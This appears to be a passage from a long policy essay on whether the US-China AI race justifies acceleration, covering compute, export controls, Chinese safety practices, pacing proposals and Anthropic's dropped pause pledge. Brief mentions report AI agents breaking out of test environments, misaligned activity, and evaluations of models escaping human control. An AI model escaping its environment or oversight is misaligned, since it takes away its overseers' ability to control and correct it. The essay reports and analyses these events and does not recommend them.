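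A lab needs only part of its compute to train its best model. RAND points out that even American companies use only a fraction of theirs this way. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for customers. A country with far less total compute can therefore still carry out one very large training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China could do this. It says China has enough chips to match the cluster of about 100,000 that Musk's xAI built in Memphis, and perhaps enough for clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. By 2030, though, a single frontier model may need millions of chips, and China's smaller total would then be a greater disadvantage.

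So China's best model can come close to the best American one while China remains far behind in how much it can do with it. Parrack emphasizes that even if both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies for office work, research or defense against cyberattacks.

Copying narrows the model gap further. Anthropic says Chinese labs have kept up through talent, loopholes in the export controls and large-scale distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic is complaining about competitors, but the mechanism makes sense because distillation costs less than discovering how to make a good model. Taking the lead this way is hard, though, because the better model has to exist first.

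Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American labs would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The size of this effect is uncertain. A unilateral slowdown would do little to change who is ahead if most of China's progress comes from copying, but if little of it does, China would close the gap in well under a year if American labs stood still.

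### Rented chips and the November rule

Chinese labs have also rented Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. On 19 November 2026, a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Nvidia had already begun to restrict such rentals. Ten days before the rule took effect, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia's partners faced a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business and that a rack of B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market.

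Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* that within a week of the rule, Asian data centres were looking for American customers and the rent for B300 chips was falling. Falling rents abroad and rising black-market prices are consistent with Chinese customers losing access, though it is too early to say how well the rule will hold.

Some banned chips may already be inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, signed a deal to rent 32 B300 servers in the country. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, a tiny fraction of the Memphis cluster. Legal access to chips abroad seems to matter more. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot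 expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely. If other Chinese labs are in the same position, the American lead should grow in 2027.

Chinese executives say much the same about chips in general. The think tank IFP quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that the company has never been short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". An executive at a large Chinese cloud company said the effect of supplying restricted American chips to China would be "huge, really huge". These statements are believable because they help Americans who want to keep the controls. Anthropic notes that in China, mainly officials and state media call the controls futile, and they would like Washington to drop them.

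The United States could still give away much of its advantage by exporting chips to China. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Trump approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, but CFR's figure of three million is hypothetical.

### What the Chinese government wants from AI

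China's national plans are mostly about using AI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through the economy, and the government's most urgent concerns are growth and the country's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only as something for which China will "explore development paths". The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so even this mention may refer to something less ambitious than an American reader would assume.

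The government's spending and organisation fit this reading. A state that badly wanted to reach AGI first would probably gather its scarce chips into one programme, and Beijing has made no concerted move to do this. Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings.

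But the lack of centralised compute shows only that Beijing has no crash programme. Washington hasn't pooled American chips either, and American labs are certainly trying to build AGI. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build it too. They don't all mean the same thing by AGI, and several prominent Chinese scientists think it will need a body that can act in the physical world. Still, Chinese companies could build AGI even if the government doesn't plan to.

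Alexander thinks the Chinese government is following a strategy that observers call "fast follow". China would take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking and accept models a year or two behind America's in the meantime. It would try to win by getting its weaker AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as "racing along other axes of progress". If Alexander is right about the strategy, Beijing probably doesn't expect superintelligence soon, because a government that did would find a two-year delay terrifying.

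Other observers believe the Chinese government is determined to win. GWU National Security Media quotes an analyst, Levesque, who says Chinese leaders "view this as an existential race" and are "hell-bent on being number one". As evidence, the article cites more than 250 AI data centres that China had built or announced by mid-2024, and a sharp rise in government efforts to recruit AI scientists from the United States. Anthropic says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that Chinese military strategists hope AI will help China's military catch up with and then surpass the American military.

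All this shows that AI matters enormously to Beijing, but not that Beijing is aiming at AGI, because a country that wanted AI in every factory and army unit would also need data centres, scientists and money. The distinction may not matter much for the China version of the race argument, since someone who fears that America will lose its military or economic position has reason to worry about a rival that is very good at using ordinary AI. But that worry is a better reason to compete in robots and drones than to hurry towards superintelligence.

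### The "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, calls the race to decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction", dangerous because acting on it could make it come true. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

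Rendall and colleagues share his doubts. They don't see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that groups with inside information and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. Transformer's article also supports the thesis, but it draws on a paper its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the two sources are hardly independent.

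The best answer to the claim that China is uninterested in AGI is that its current intentions don't reliably predict its future ones. Situational Awareness concedes that many people count China out, but argues that the Chinese Communist Party will have "a clear path to being competitive" once it takes AGI seriously. On this view, it would be foolish for American labs to slow down on the grounds that Beijing is uninterested, because that could change at any time and they would by then have wasted their lead.

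There are signs that Beijing is starting to take existential risk from AI seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to a LessWrong post that month, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Sheehan had earlier told Transformer that the party treats AI as a tool for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

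The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders don't take superintelligence seriously, which is one of the arguments for the "fiction" thesis. But someone who believes an intelligence explosion could kill everyone may want to prevent one rather than start one, and a warning about losing control is unlikely to be an announcement of a race. A single essay, even one in Qiushi, is also not a decision by the leadership.

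A change of mind in Beijing would not give China more chips either. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, treats 2027 and 2028 as the crucial years and predicts that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, will still be behind throughout them. SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, which only one Dutch company has managed to make. China could pool the chips it has, but Washington would probably have some warning, because moving scarce chips away from Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies would be hard to hide.

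On the public evidence, Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the Chinese state isn't racing to build AGI. This doesn't show that China wouldn't build it, since Chinese labs are trying to and are less than a year behind. If American labs stopped for good, Chinese labs would probably build AGI eventually, but there is much less evidence that they would do it as quickly without American labs to follow.

### How Chinese labs test for safety

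Anthropic argues that Chinese labs are less careful than American ones, and until recently the published evidence supported this. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published tests of whether their models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model from 2025 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

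A larger count had a similar result. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026, of which 3.6 per cent, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. Both counts cover only publications. A lab can test a model without publishing the results, but outsiders can't credit it for those tests.

Chinese AI companies began to change their safety practices in the autumn of 2026. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included independent tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages.

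Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, which is far above its predecessor's 33. Like some American labs, Moonshot gave up some performance for safety but still released a model much more dangerous for hacking than its predecessor.

The government is moving in the same direction. In September it added loss of control to the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, and officials have since announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Thorbecke thinks self-interest explains much of this, because a party obsessed with control has little reason to let autonomous machines escape it. That seems right, and it makes the new caution more likely to last than if it were meant to please foreigners. In the worked example above, this should lower *h*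 for someone who had assumed Chinese labs would be reckless, but hardly change it for someone who mainly fears a careful dictatorship.

### What safety rules would cost

Even if China were racing as hard as it could, safety rules would threaten the American lead only if they slowed American labs meaningfully. In 2025, Alexander tried to estimate the size of that slowdown, starting with the bills then under discussion, mainly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These would require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models can help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government about any that can.

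Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, were doing similar tests on budgets he guessed were $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the work itself. Training GPT-6 would cost perhaps $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested an overall figure of 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the rules campaigners were likely to want next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

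A 2 per cent rise in costs reduces a tenfold advantage to about 9.8-fold. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the loss is three to six days.

The estimate is good for the rules he considered, but it mostly measures financial costs. A rule that makes a lab wait delays it no matter how many chips it has. If a law kept a finished model in testing for a month, and the lab couldn't use it for research during that time, the delay would use up a month of a six-to-nine-month lead. If the lab could use the model internally, it would lose some sales but hardly any research progress. Asking whether a rule applies to release or to internal use could settle many of the arguments about safety rules and China.

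Alexander admits that he could be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there could be ten such rules. He responds by comparing the rules with chip policy. The Institute for Progress projected that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington also allowed sales of advanced chips. Anyone who opposes a 1 per cent cost because of China ought to be far more upset about chip sales, yet David Sacks opposed safety rules and supported the sales.

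If Sacks replied that chip sales are not a loss by his idea of winning, he would have to give up the claim that a few days' delay in training a model could be decisive.

Some safety rules could even lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, which should make the weights harder for China to steal. Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder. Alexander thinks rules about ordinary uses of AI are more likely to help China. His example is Colorado's 2024 law, which requires schools, hospitals and small businesses to assess their AI for discrimination every year. This might discourage them from using AI, which is the area where China hopes to win.

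### What a slowdown would cost

Pacing is much more demanding than testing. Parrack means measures such as capping the compute that labs use for research while letting them continue to deploy AI. He assumes the safety case for pacing is sound and asks only whether the United States is in a position to do it, concluding that it probably is.

Parrack's first reason is that rushing has caused delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026. Its agents had broken out of their test environments, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this, though Parrack can't show how much. He also thinks a slowdown would give labs time to protect their secrets, and that if they stay unprotected, China could steal them and erase most of the US lead overnight.

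But the main argument is about compute. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab, with 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese lab, does research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. The speedup is close to the square root of 3.5 because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the rate of discovery. The US lab could then match the Chinese lab with a fraction of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

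If American research were nearly twice as fast as Chinese research, the gap should have widened noticeably since January 2025, but it seems to have stayed about the same. The advantage may be recent, since Parrack expects compute to matter more as AI does more of the research. Or perhaps Chinese labs have made up the difference by copying. In that case America has less room to slow down than Parrack thinks, but slowing down would also reduce its lead by less, because China would slow down too.

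Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest limiting the share of compute that labs use for capabilities research, which makes models more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, a lab uses 64 per cent of its compute for capabilities research before any cap. If a Chinese lab kept using 64 per cent while a US lab with 3.5 times its compute followed the 15 per cent cap, the US lab would fall slightly behind, with about 0.8 times as much compute for capabilities research. A cap of about 18 per cent would leave the two level.

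Parrack considers three objections to relying on compute, one of which is that China might pool its chips when American companies can't. At a ratio of nine to one, though, any American lab with more than a ninth of the country's compute has more than all of China. Parrack also calculates that if China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. That figure assumes only one American programme matches China's. If three labs each did so, the ratio would still be 15.

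Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that the export controls might fail during a slowdown. If large chip sales cut the American compute advantage to two to one, a lab with a quarter of American compute would have half as much as a Chinese programme that pooled the country's compute. American labs can slow down without falling behind only while the controls hold, so people who want them to slow down need chip enforcement at least as much as people who want them to race.

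Parrack's remaining objection is that America might lose its lead by accident. This mistake would be easier to correct than most, because a paced lab would still own its chips and could quickly move them back to research. But the lab would have to notice in time, and current estimates of the lead are uncertain by about three months. The sensible precaution is to keep a margin. Parrack suggests that the United States could set its research spending at, say, twice China's and still have plenty of compute left for safety and security.

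Whether the American lead is long enough to allow a slowdown for safety depends on how much time safety needs. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (September 2026) makes slowing down conditional on Washington getting serious about securing Chinese restraint in return. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any estimate of the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If that failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have America resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

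## Whether the argument makes safety staff readier to accelerate

Lab staff can act on the race argument whether or not the facts support it. The argument might persuade people worried about AI risk to join a lab, stay despite doubts, move from safety work to capabilities research, or accept weaker safety promises from their employer. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, where many safety-motivated researchers work, and mainly concerns rivalry with OpenAI and Google rather than China.

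### Joining a lab

Anthropic's reputation for caution seems to have helped it recruit from other American labs. Fortune (2025) gives the example of Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 and criticised his old employer for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Leike was comparing two American companies, so he would have had the same reason to move if China had no AI industry.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his reasons more fully when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He thought AI had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that nobody, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He believed the benefits did not justify the risk, and that the only good argument for building it was that someone else might do so instead.

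Carlsmith's tolerance of Anthropic's existence therefore depends on the race argument. Without it, he would think no company should be trying to build superintelligence, and he said a wiser world would not allow any of them to. But he relied on it less in choosing his own job. He thought he could do useful work on Claude, and that taking a job at a harmful company could be right if one's own work there did good. The rivals he described were developers who would charge ahead whatever anyone else did, and they could be American or Chinese. He also expected to worry more about misalignment, relative to threats such as AI-powered authoritarianism, than a typical Anthropic colleague did.

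Other people join to reduce the danger. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, said there was a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control very soon. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team to reduce that risk. Someone can join for this reason without believing that OpenAI should beat anyone.

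### How Anthropic's strategy changed

Zarkesh's letter to former colleagues, published in November 2026, is the most detailed inside account of how the race argument may have changed a lab. Zarkesh joined for altruistic reasons, then spent almost two years first training models to use computers and later leading a team that built research infrastructure. Both jobs help a lab improve its models faster.

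According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward. Over time, it came to believe that pushing towards recursive self-improvement was desirable, not just acceptable.

The middle position was probably never stable. The frontier moves whenever a rival releases a better model, so a lab that wants to stay near it has to improve as fast as the leaders. If several labs follow this policy, each can make the others go faster while sincerely believing it is only keeping up. Anthropic could have moved from the second position to the third without ever deciding to abandon its principles.

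Zarkesh also gives two examples of safety policies that gave way to competition. One was Anthropic's promise to pause under certain conditions. The other was a plan, which Anthropic reversed, to drop zero data retention, an option that lets business customers use its models without the company storing their data.

It is harder to say how much of this the race argument caused. A company with no altruistic theory about its rivals would also want to keep up with them, because customers prefer better models. Anthropic needed a great deal of money for compute, and investors wanted growth. Zarkesh claims that the altruistic theory made these pressures harder to resist, because staff could see giving in to them as a way of protecting the world. That is plausible, but a company motivated only by money could have taken the same three steps.

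### The incentive to distrust rivals

Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely on the grounds that it doesn't trust others to lead. Zarkesh worries that this gives the company an incentive to think badly of its competitors, especially Sam Altman and OpenAI. If staff came to believe that OpenAI would be about as careful as Anthropic, they would find it much harder to defend their own acceleration on safety grounds.

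In the earlier worked example, a lab is supposed to estimate *h*, the extra harm from a rival's win, before it decides whether to race. Zarkesh describes the opposite, a lab that is already racing and therefore needs *h* to be high. This could happen without anyone lying, if staff simply scrutinised good news about OpenAI more closely than bad news.

Zarkesh says the same incentive affects individuals, and that people who see themselves as altruists find it very unpleasant to consider that their work may have done harm. Zarkesh had been proud of the work at Anthropic, but found the possibility of harm harder to dismiss as rival labs came to share more of Anthropic's concerns about AI. Zarkesh began to question the company's effect on the world while working there, but saw the full extent of this motivated reasoning only after leaving. Over the next three months, Zarkesh had hundreds of conversations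 with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists.

The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying Business Insider in *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), adds that Zarkesh used to call Anthropic's culture a "hive mind" while working there. Amodei's leadership style may have contributed. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), he leads the staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". He writes at length about China in his published essays, so staff have certainly encountered his views on it, but that doesn't show that they worked faster as a result.

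Jacob Coxon, who also left Anthropic in 2026, noticed something similar but put more emphasis on China. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. But he also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, whereas Zarkesh thinks it had. Coxon may have missed the main example, because he spent only four months there and arrived after Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge.

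People who leave a company also have a reason to think badly of it, since they will want to believe they were right to give up a good job. The staff Zarkesh talked to at other labs had their own reason to welcome the claim that Anthropic was too suspicious of them. Anthropic's suspicion could still be correct. IT之家 reports that Zarkesh accepts there are historical reasons for Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had left over safety.

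A better test is whether Anthropic's opinion of its rivals improves when their behaviour does. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September 2026 that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky and that he favoured binding rules to slow the companies down, according to Fortune (2026). In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well the models predict text and which labs normally keep secret. Zarkesh calls this an "olive branch" because OpenAI published them without knowing whether anyone else would do the same.

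Amodei published a long essay on slowing the frontier at about the same time. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026), counts 4,033 words in it and one sentence praising OpenAI's disclosure. Zarkesh considered this dismissive. But the letter also concedes that a limit based on perplexity might suit OpenAI commercially, and that perplexity is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, so Amodei could have had good reasons for saying so little. One sentence is weak evidence of prejudice, though Amodei missed a chance to encourage a rival that had just done what Anthropic says it wants rivals to do.

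China is a smaller part of the letter. Zarkesh writes that Anthropic has sped up China's progress, because Chinese labs distil its models, and that "dogmatic and hawkish" views of both China and its competitors have made cooperation harder. Zarkesh does not describe any colleague who worked faster to beat China.

The incentive to distrust rivals might nevertheless be stronger when the rivals are Chinese. An Anthropic researcher can have lunch with someone from OpenAI and learn that they share the same fears, but can rarely do this with someone from DeepSeek. Such conversations changed Zarkesh's own opinions.

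Anthropic already had one reply to this criticism. Amodei defends the company's position at the frontier as a "race to the top", in which a leading developer's safety advances spread to its competitors. According to IT之家, Zarkesh answers that it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people you want to influence. When 新智元 summarised the letter in early December, it reported no response from Anthropic or its staff.

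### Reasons for staying

Holden Karnofsky makes the most developed case for staying. He co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he has a strong personal interest in the company, but his arguments don't depend on that interest.

According to Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, who interviewed him, Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as it could, but gives roughly even odds that things will go well even if people remain reckless. Karnofsky also rejects the view that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where they all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race.

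If some developers want to go fast whatever anyone else does, a careful lab can't get them to stop by reassuring them, and it loses its influence if it drops out. Karnofsky's case also depends on small improvements being worthwhile. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that many concrete safety projects are now ready for people to work on. Someone who thinks the odds of avoiding disaster are about even can reasonably stay to improve them a little, but someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain without a halt will see the same projects as a distraction and be more troubled by how much their employer speeds up AI development.

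Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, has offered a limited defence of the company that doesn't appeal to fear of a rival. When he confirmed Coxon's warning in September 2026, he wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

None of these three makes China his main reason for working at Anthropic. This is some evidence that the China version of the argument matters less to such people than the company version, but they were writing for readers who care about AI safety and would naturally give reasons those readers respect. They may say more about China at work. China is more prominent in the company's strategy, which the critical essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* describes as encouraging the West to race, securing a lead over China, and then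 perhaps slowing down briefly. That is close to the plan Amodei has set out.

Safety-motivated staff also have reasons to stay that have nothing to do with a rival. An Anthropic employee who publicly discussed Carlsmith's decision thought that shares in the company had very little effect on their own judgement. They worried more about the influence of their social circle, a secure high-status job and the feeling of being in the know. Others in the discussion were less sure that people could notice when money was affecting their judgement.

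Even generous people have a financial reason to want Anthropic to do well. According to another employee, the company will match early staff members' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. Someone who plans to give everything away can therefore do much more of what they consider good if Anthropic succeeds. A researcher might sincerely say that Anthropic must stay ahead of less careful labs, while also having all these other reasons to want it to.

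### Moving to capabilities work

There is less evidence that the race argument moves people from safety teams to capabilities teams. Zarkesh joined to do work that improved models, so the letter is not an example of someone leaving safety for capabilities. Zarkesh does report movement in the other direction in 2026, when Anthropic reassigned a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety and delayed its next large training run.

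The blurred line between safety and capabilities work may speed up a lab more than researchers moving from one to the other. Labs hope that AI models will do much of the research needed to control their successors. If so, a researcher who wants safer AI has a reason to want more capable models soon, and anyone who builds those models can describe the work as helping safety. If a careless rival might build them first, the researcher will also feel short of time.

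Hiring could have a similar result through a selection effect, where a group's opinions change because of who joins and who leaves, without anyone changing their mind. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report that Amodei worried new hires weren't coming for the company's mission. If he was right, Anthropic's staff could become keener on speed because the company had hired people who were never very frightened of AI. An outsider could easily mistake this for evidence that the race argument had persuaded the original staff.

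### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The race argument appears most clearly in what the labs have said about their own safety promises. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its models if they were about to become more dangerous and it could not put adequate protections in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

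Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) blames a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it made little sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which quotes the interview, Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

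Semafor noted that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. This version of the race argument is about competition between companies, and it applies to a competitor in any country.

Karnofsky is a clear case of a safety-motivated employee using the race argument to loosen a safety commitment. He led the work on the new policy and had been pushing for the change for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says it was never a good idea to "get responsible actors to unilaterally slow down when others won't". He says he is excited about the new policy and doesn't regard it as a sad necessity.

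Rivals were only part of Karnofsky's case. He also expected a long period in which a lab could neither show that its models were safe nor convince outsiders that they were dangerous. Anthropic had already met this problem when assessing whether its models could help people make biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought a pause during such a period would look like crying wolf, though he could imagine a future in which pausing unilaterally was the best way to raise the alarm.

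The old policy also gave Anthropic's staff an incentive to convince themselves that a model hadn't crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would have triggered very burdensome protections or a pause. This would be a good argument for changing the rule even if Anthropic had no competitors. It is also a little like Zarkesh's complaint, because in both cases people find it hard to judge evidence fairly when one answer would force the company to stop.

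Karnofsky describes the race differently from Anthropic's official policy. Anthropic calls it a collective action problem, which implies that developers would be better off if they could all agree to hold back. Karnofsky says he does not see it as a coordination problem, because he doesn't find it plausible that other developers would hold back too. On his view, a lab that wants everyone to slow down would probably need governments to force some developers to do so.

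Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they write that Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, or kept it and later used an escape clause. They thought it better to drop the promise openly. They also valued the new requirement to publish reports on overall risk every three to six months, although Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself.

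Anthropic had loosened the escape clause well before it dropped the promise to pause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor whose reckless progress threatened an imminent global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended it to any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, so an ordinary competitor could now qualify.

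Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar one, or if it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor has good protections and its own are worse. Neither promise applies if the race is close and at least one rival is careless. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts the least safety in that situation, which Anthropic thinks is likely.

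Williams and Freund also worried that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted similar policies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more about their risks. They thought, too, that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Four months later, Amodei partly addressed this criticism by asking Congress for binding tests.

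China is relevant to the new policy mainly because of security. The old policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from state-backed thieves. Version 3.0 includes that standard only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anyone who mainly fears China should find it strange to weaken this promise. Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could not meet the standard in the time available without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The company instead plans ambitious research projects on security. Someone who accepts the China version of the race argument might agree with him, but they would be taking on a greater risk of theft to avoid falling behind.

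Anthropic hasn't blamed competition for every rule it has loosened. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new danger level in advance, saying the commitment added unnecessary complexity. It later stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders, on the grounds that model theft contributed little to the dangers in question. Anthropic may have had other reasons too, but attributing every loosened rule to the race argument would overstate the argument's influence.

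The end of the pause promise also changed the terms on which staff had joined. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Choosing an employer is one such decision, and anyone who joined Anthropic because it had promised to stop if necessary now had to decide whether their other reasons for working there were good enough. Zarkesh counts the change against the company, but other employees may have stayed because they agreed with Karnofsky or because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

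### OpenAI's clause and Google's pledge

OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety policy in April 2025. If another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The exception applies equally to American and Chinese developers. OpenAI kept more of its commitment than Anthropic did, because a rival must release something dangerous before the exception applies, but one careless company's release could still lead OpenAI to lower its standards.

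In February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, pointed to a global competition for AI leadership and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". This is the version of the race argument that warns against authoritarian states taking the lead.

Of the three companies, Google gave the reason closest to the argument made in Washington, but it was explaining a change that let it do more work for armies and security services. The pledge it changed did not concern pausing or losing control of a model. Anthropic and OpenAI cited other developers when they loosened promises about catastrophic risk. None of these changes shows what employees thought. A board can adopt a policy that many staff dislike, and safety teams may accept it because they cannot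 stop it.

### An engineer who left and one who joined the race

Talk of China can also drive researchers away. Yao Shunyu, a physicist who trained at Tsinghua and Stanford, worked at Anthropic from October 2024 to September 2025 and contributed to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Tech Buzz China's *YAO Shunyu (Stanford physics) (姚顺宇)* (2026), he gave the company's anti-China stance as a reason for leaving. He left the same month Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from using its models.

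Yao then joined the main team behind Google's Gemini models, so Anthropic lost a researcher to one of its closest rivals, but American labs as a whole lost nothing. Nothing in that account indicates that he had joined Anthropic out of worry about AI, so it is weak evidence about safety-motivated staff. But if people who dislike the talk about China leave and people who don't mind it stay, the remaining staff will agree with it more, which would also be a selection effect.

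Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, makes a version of the argument from the Chinese side. He writes kernels, the low-level code that makes models run efficiently on chips. In a blog post of 13 September 2026, he predicted that within a year AI would probably write them as well as he does. He explained that he keeps working because, if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's models, other companies would still build theirs and end his career. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he wrote, as translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026).

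Liu worried first about his job, not human extinction, so he is not a Chinese counterpart to Carlsmith. But he used the same reasoning about replaceability that American staff use, and he also feared a rival's victory. He especially did not want Anthropic to control AGI, and compared that outcome to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He said he chose DeepSeek because it gives powerful AI to everyone cheaply and openly, which he hoped would help prevent a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves.

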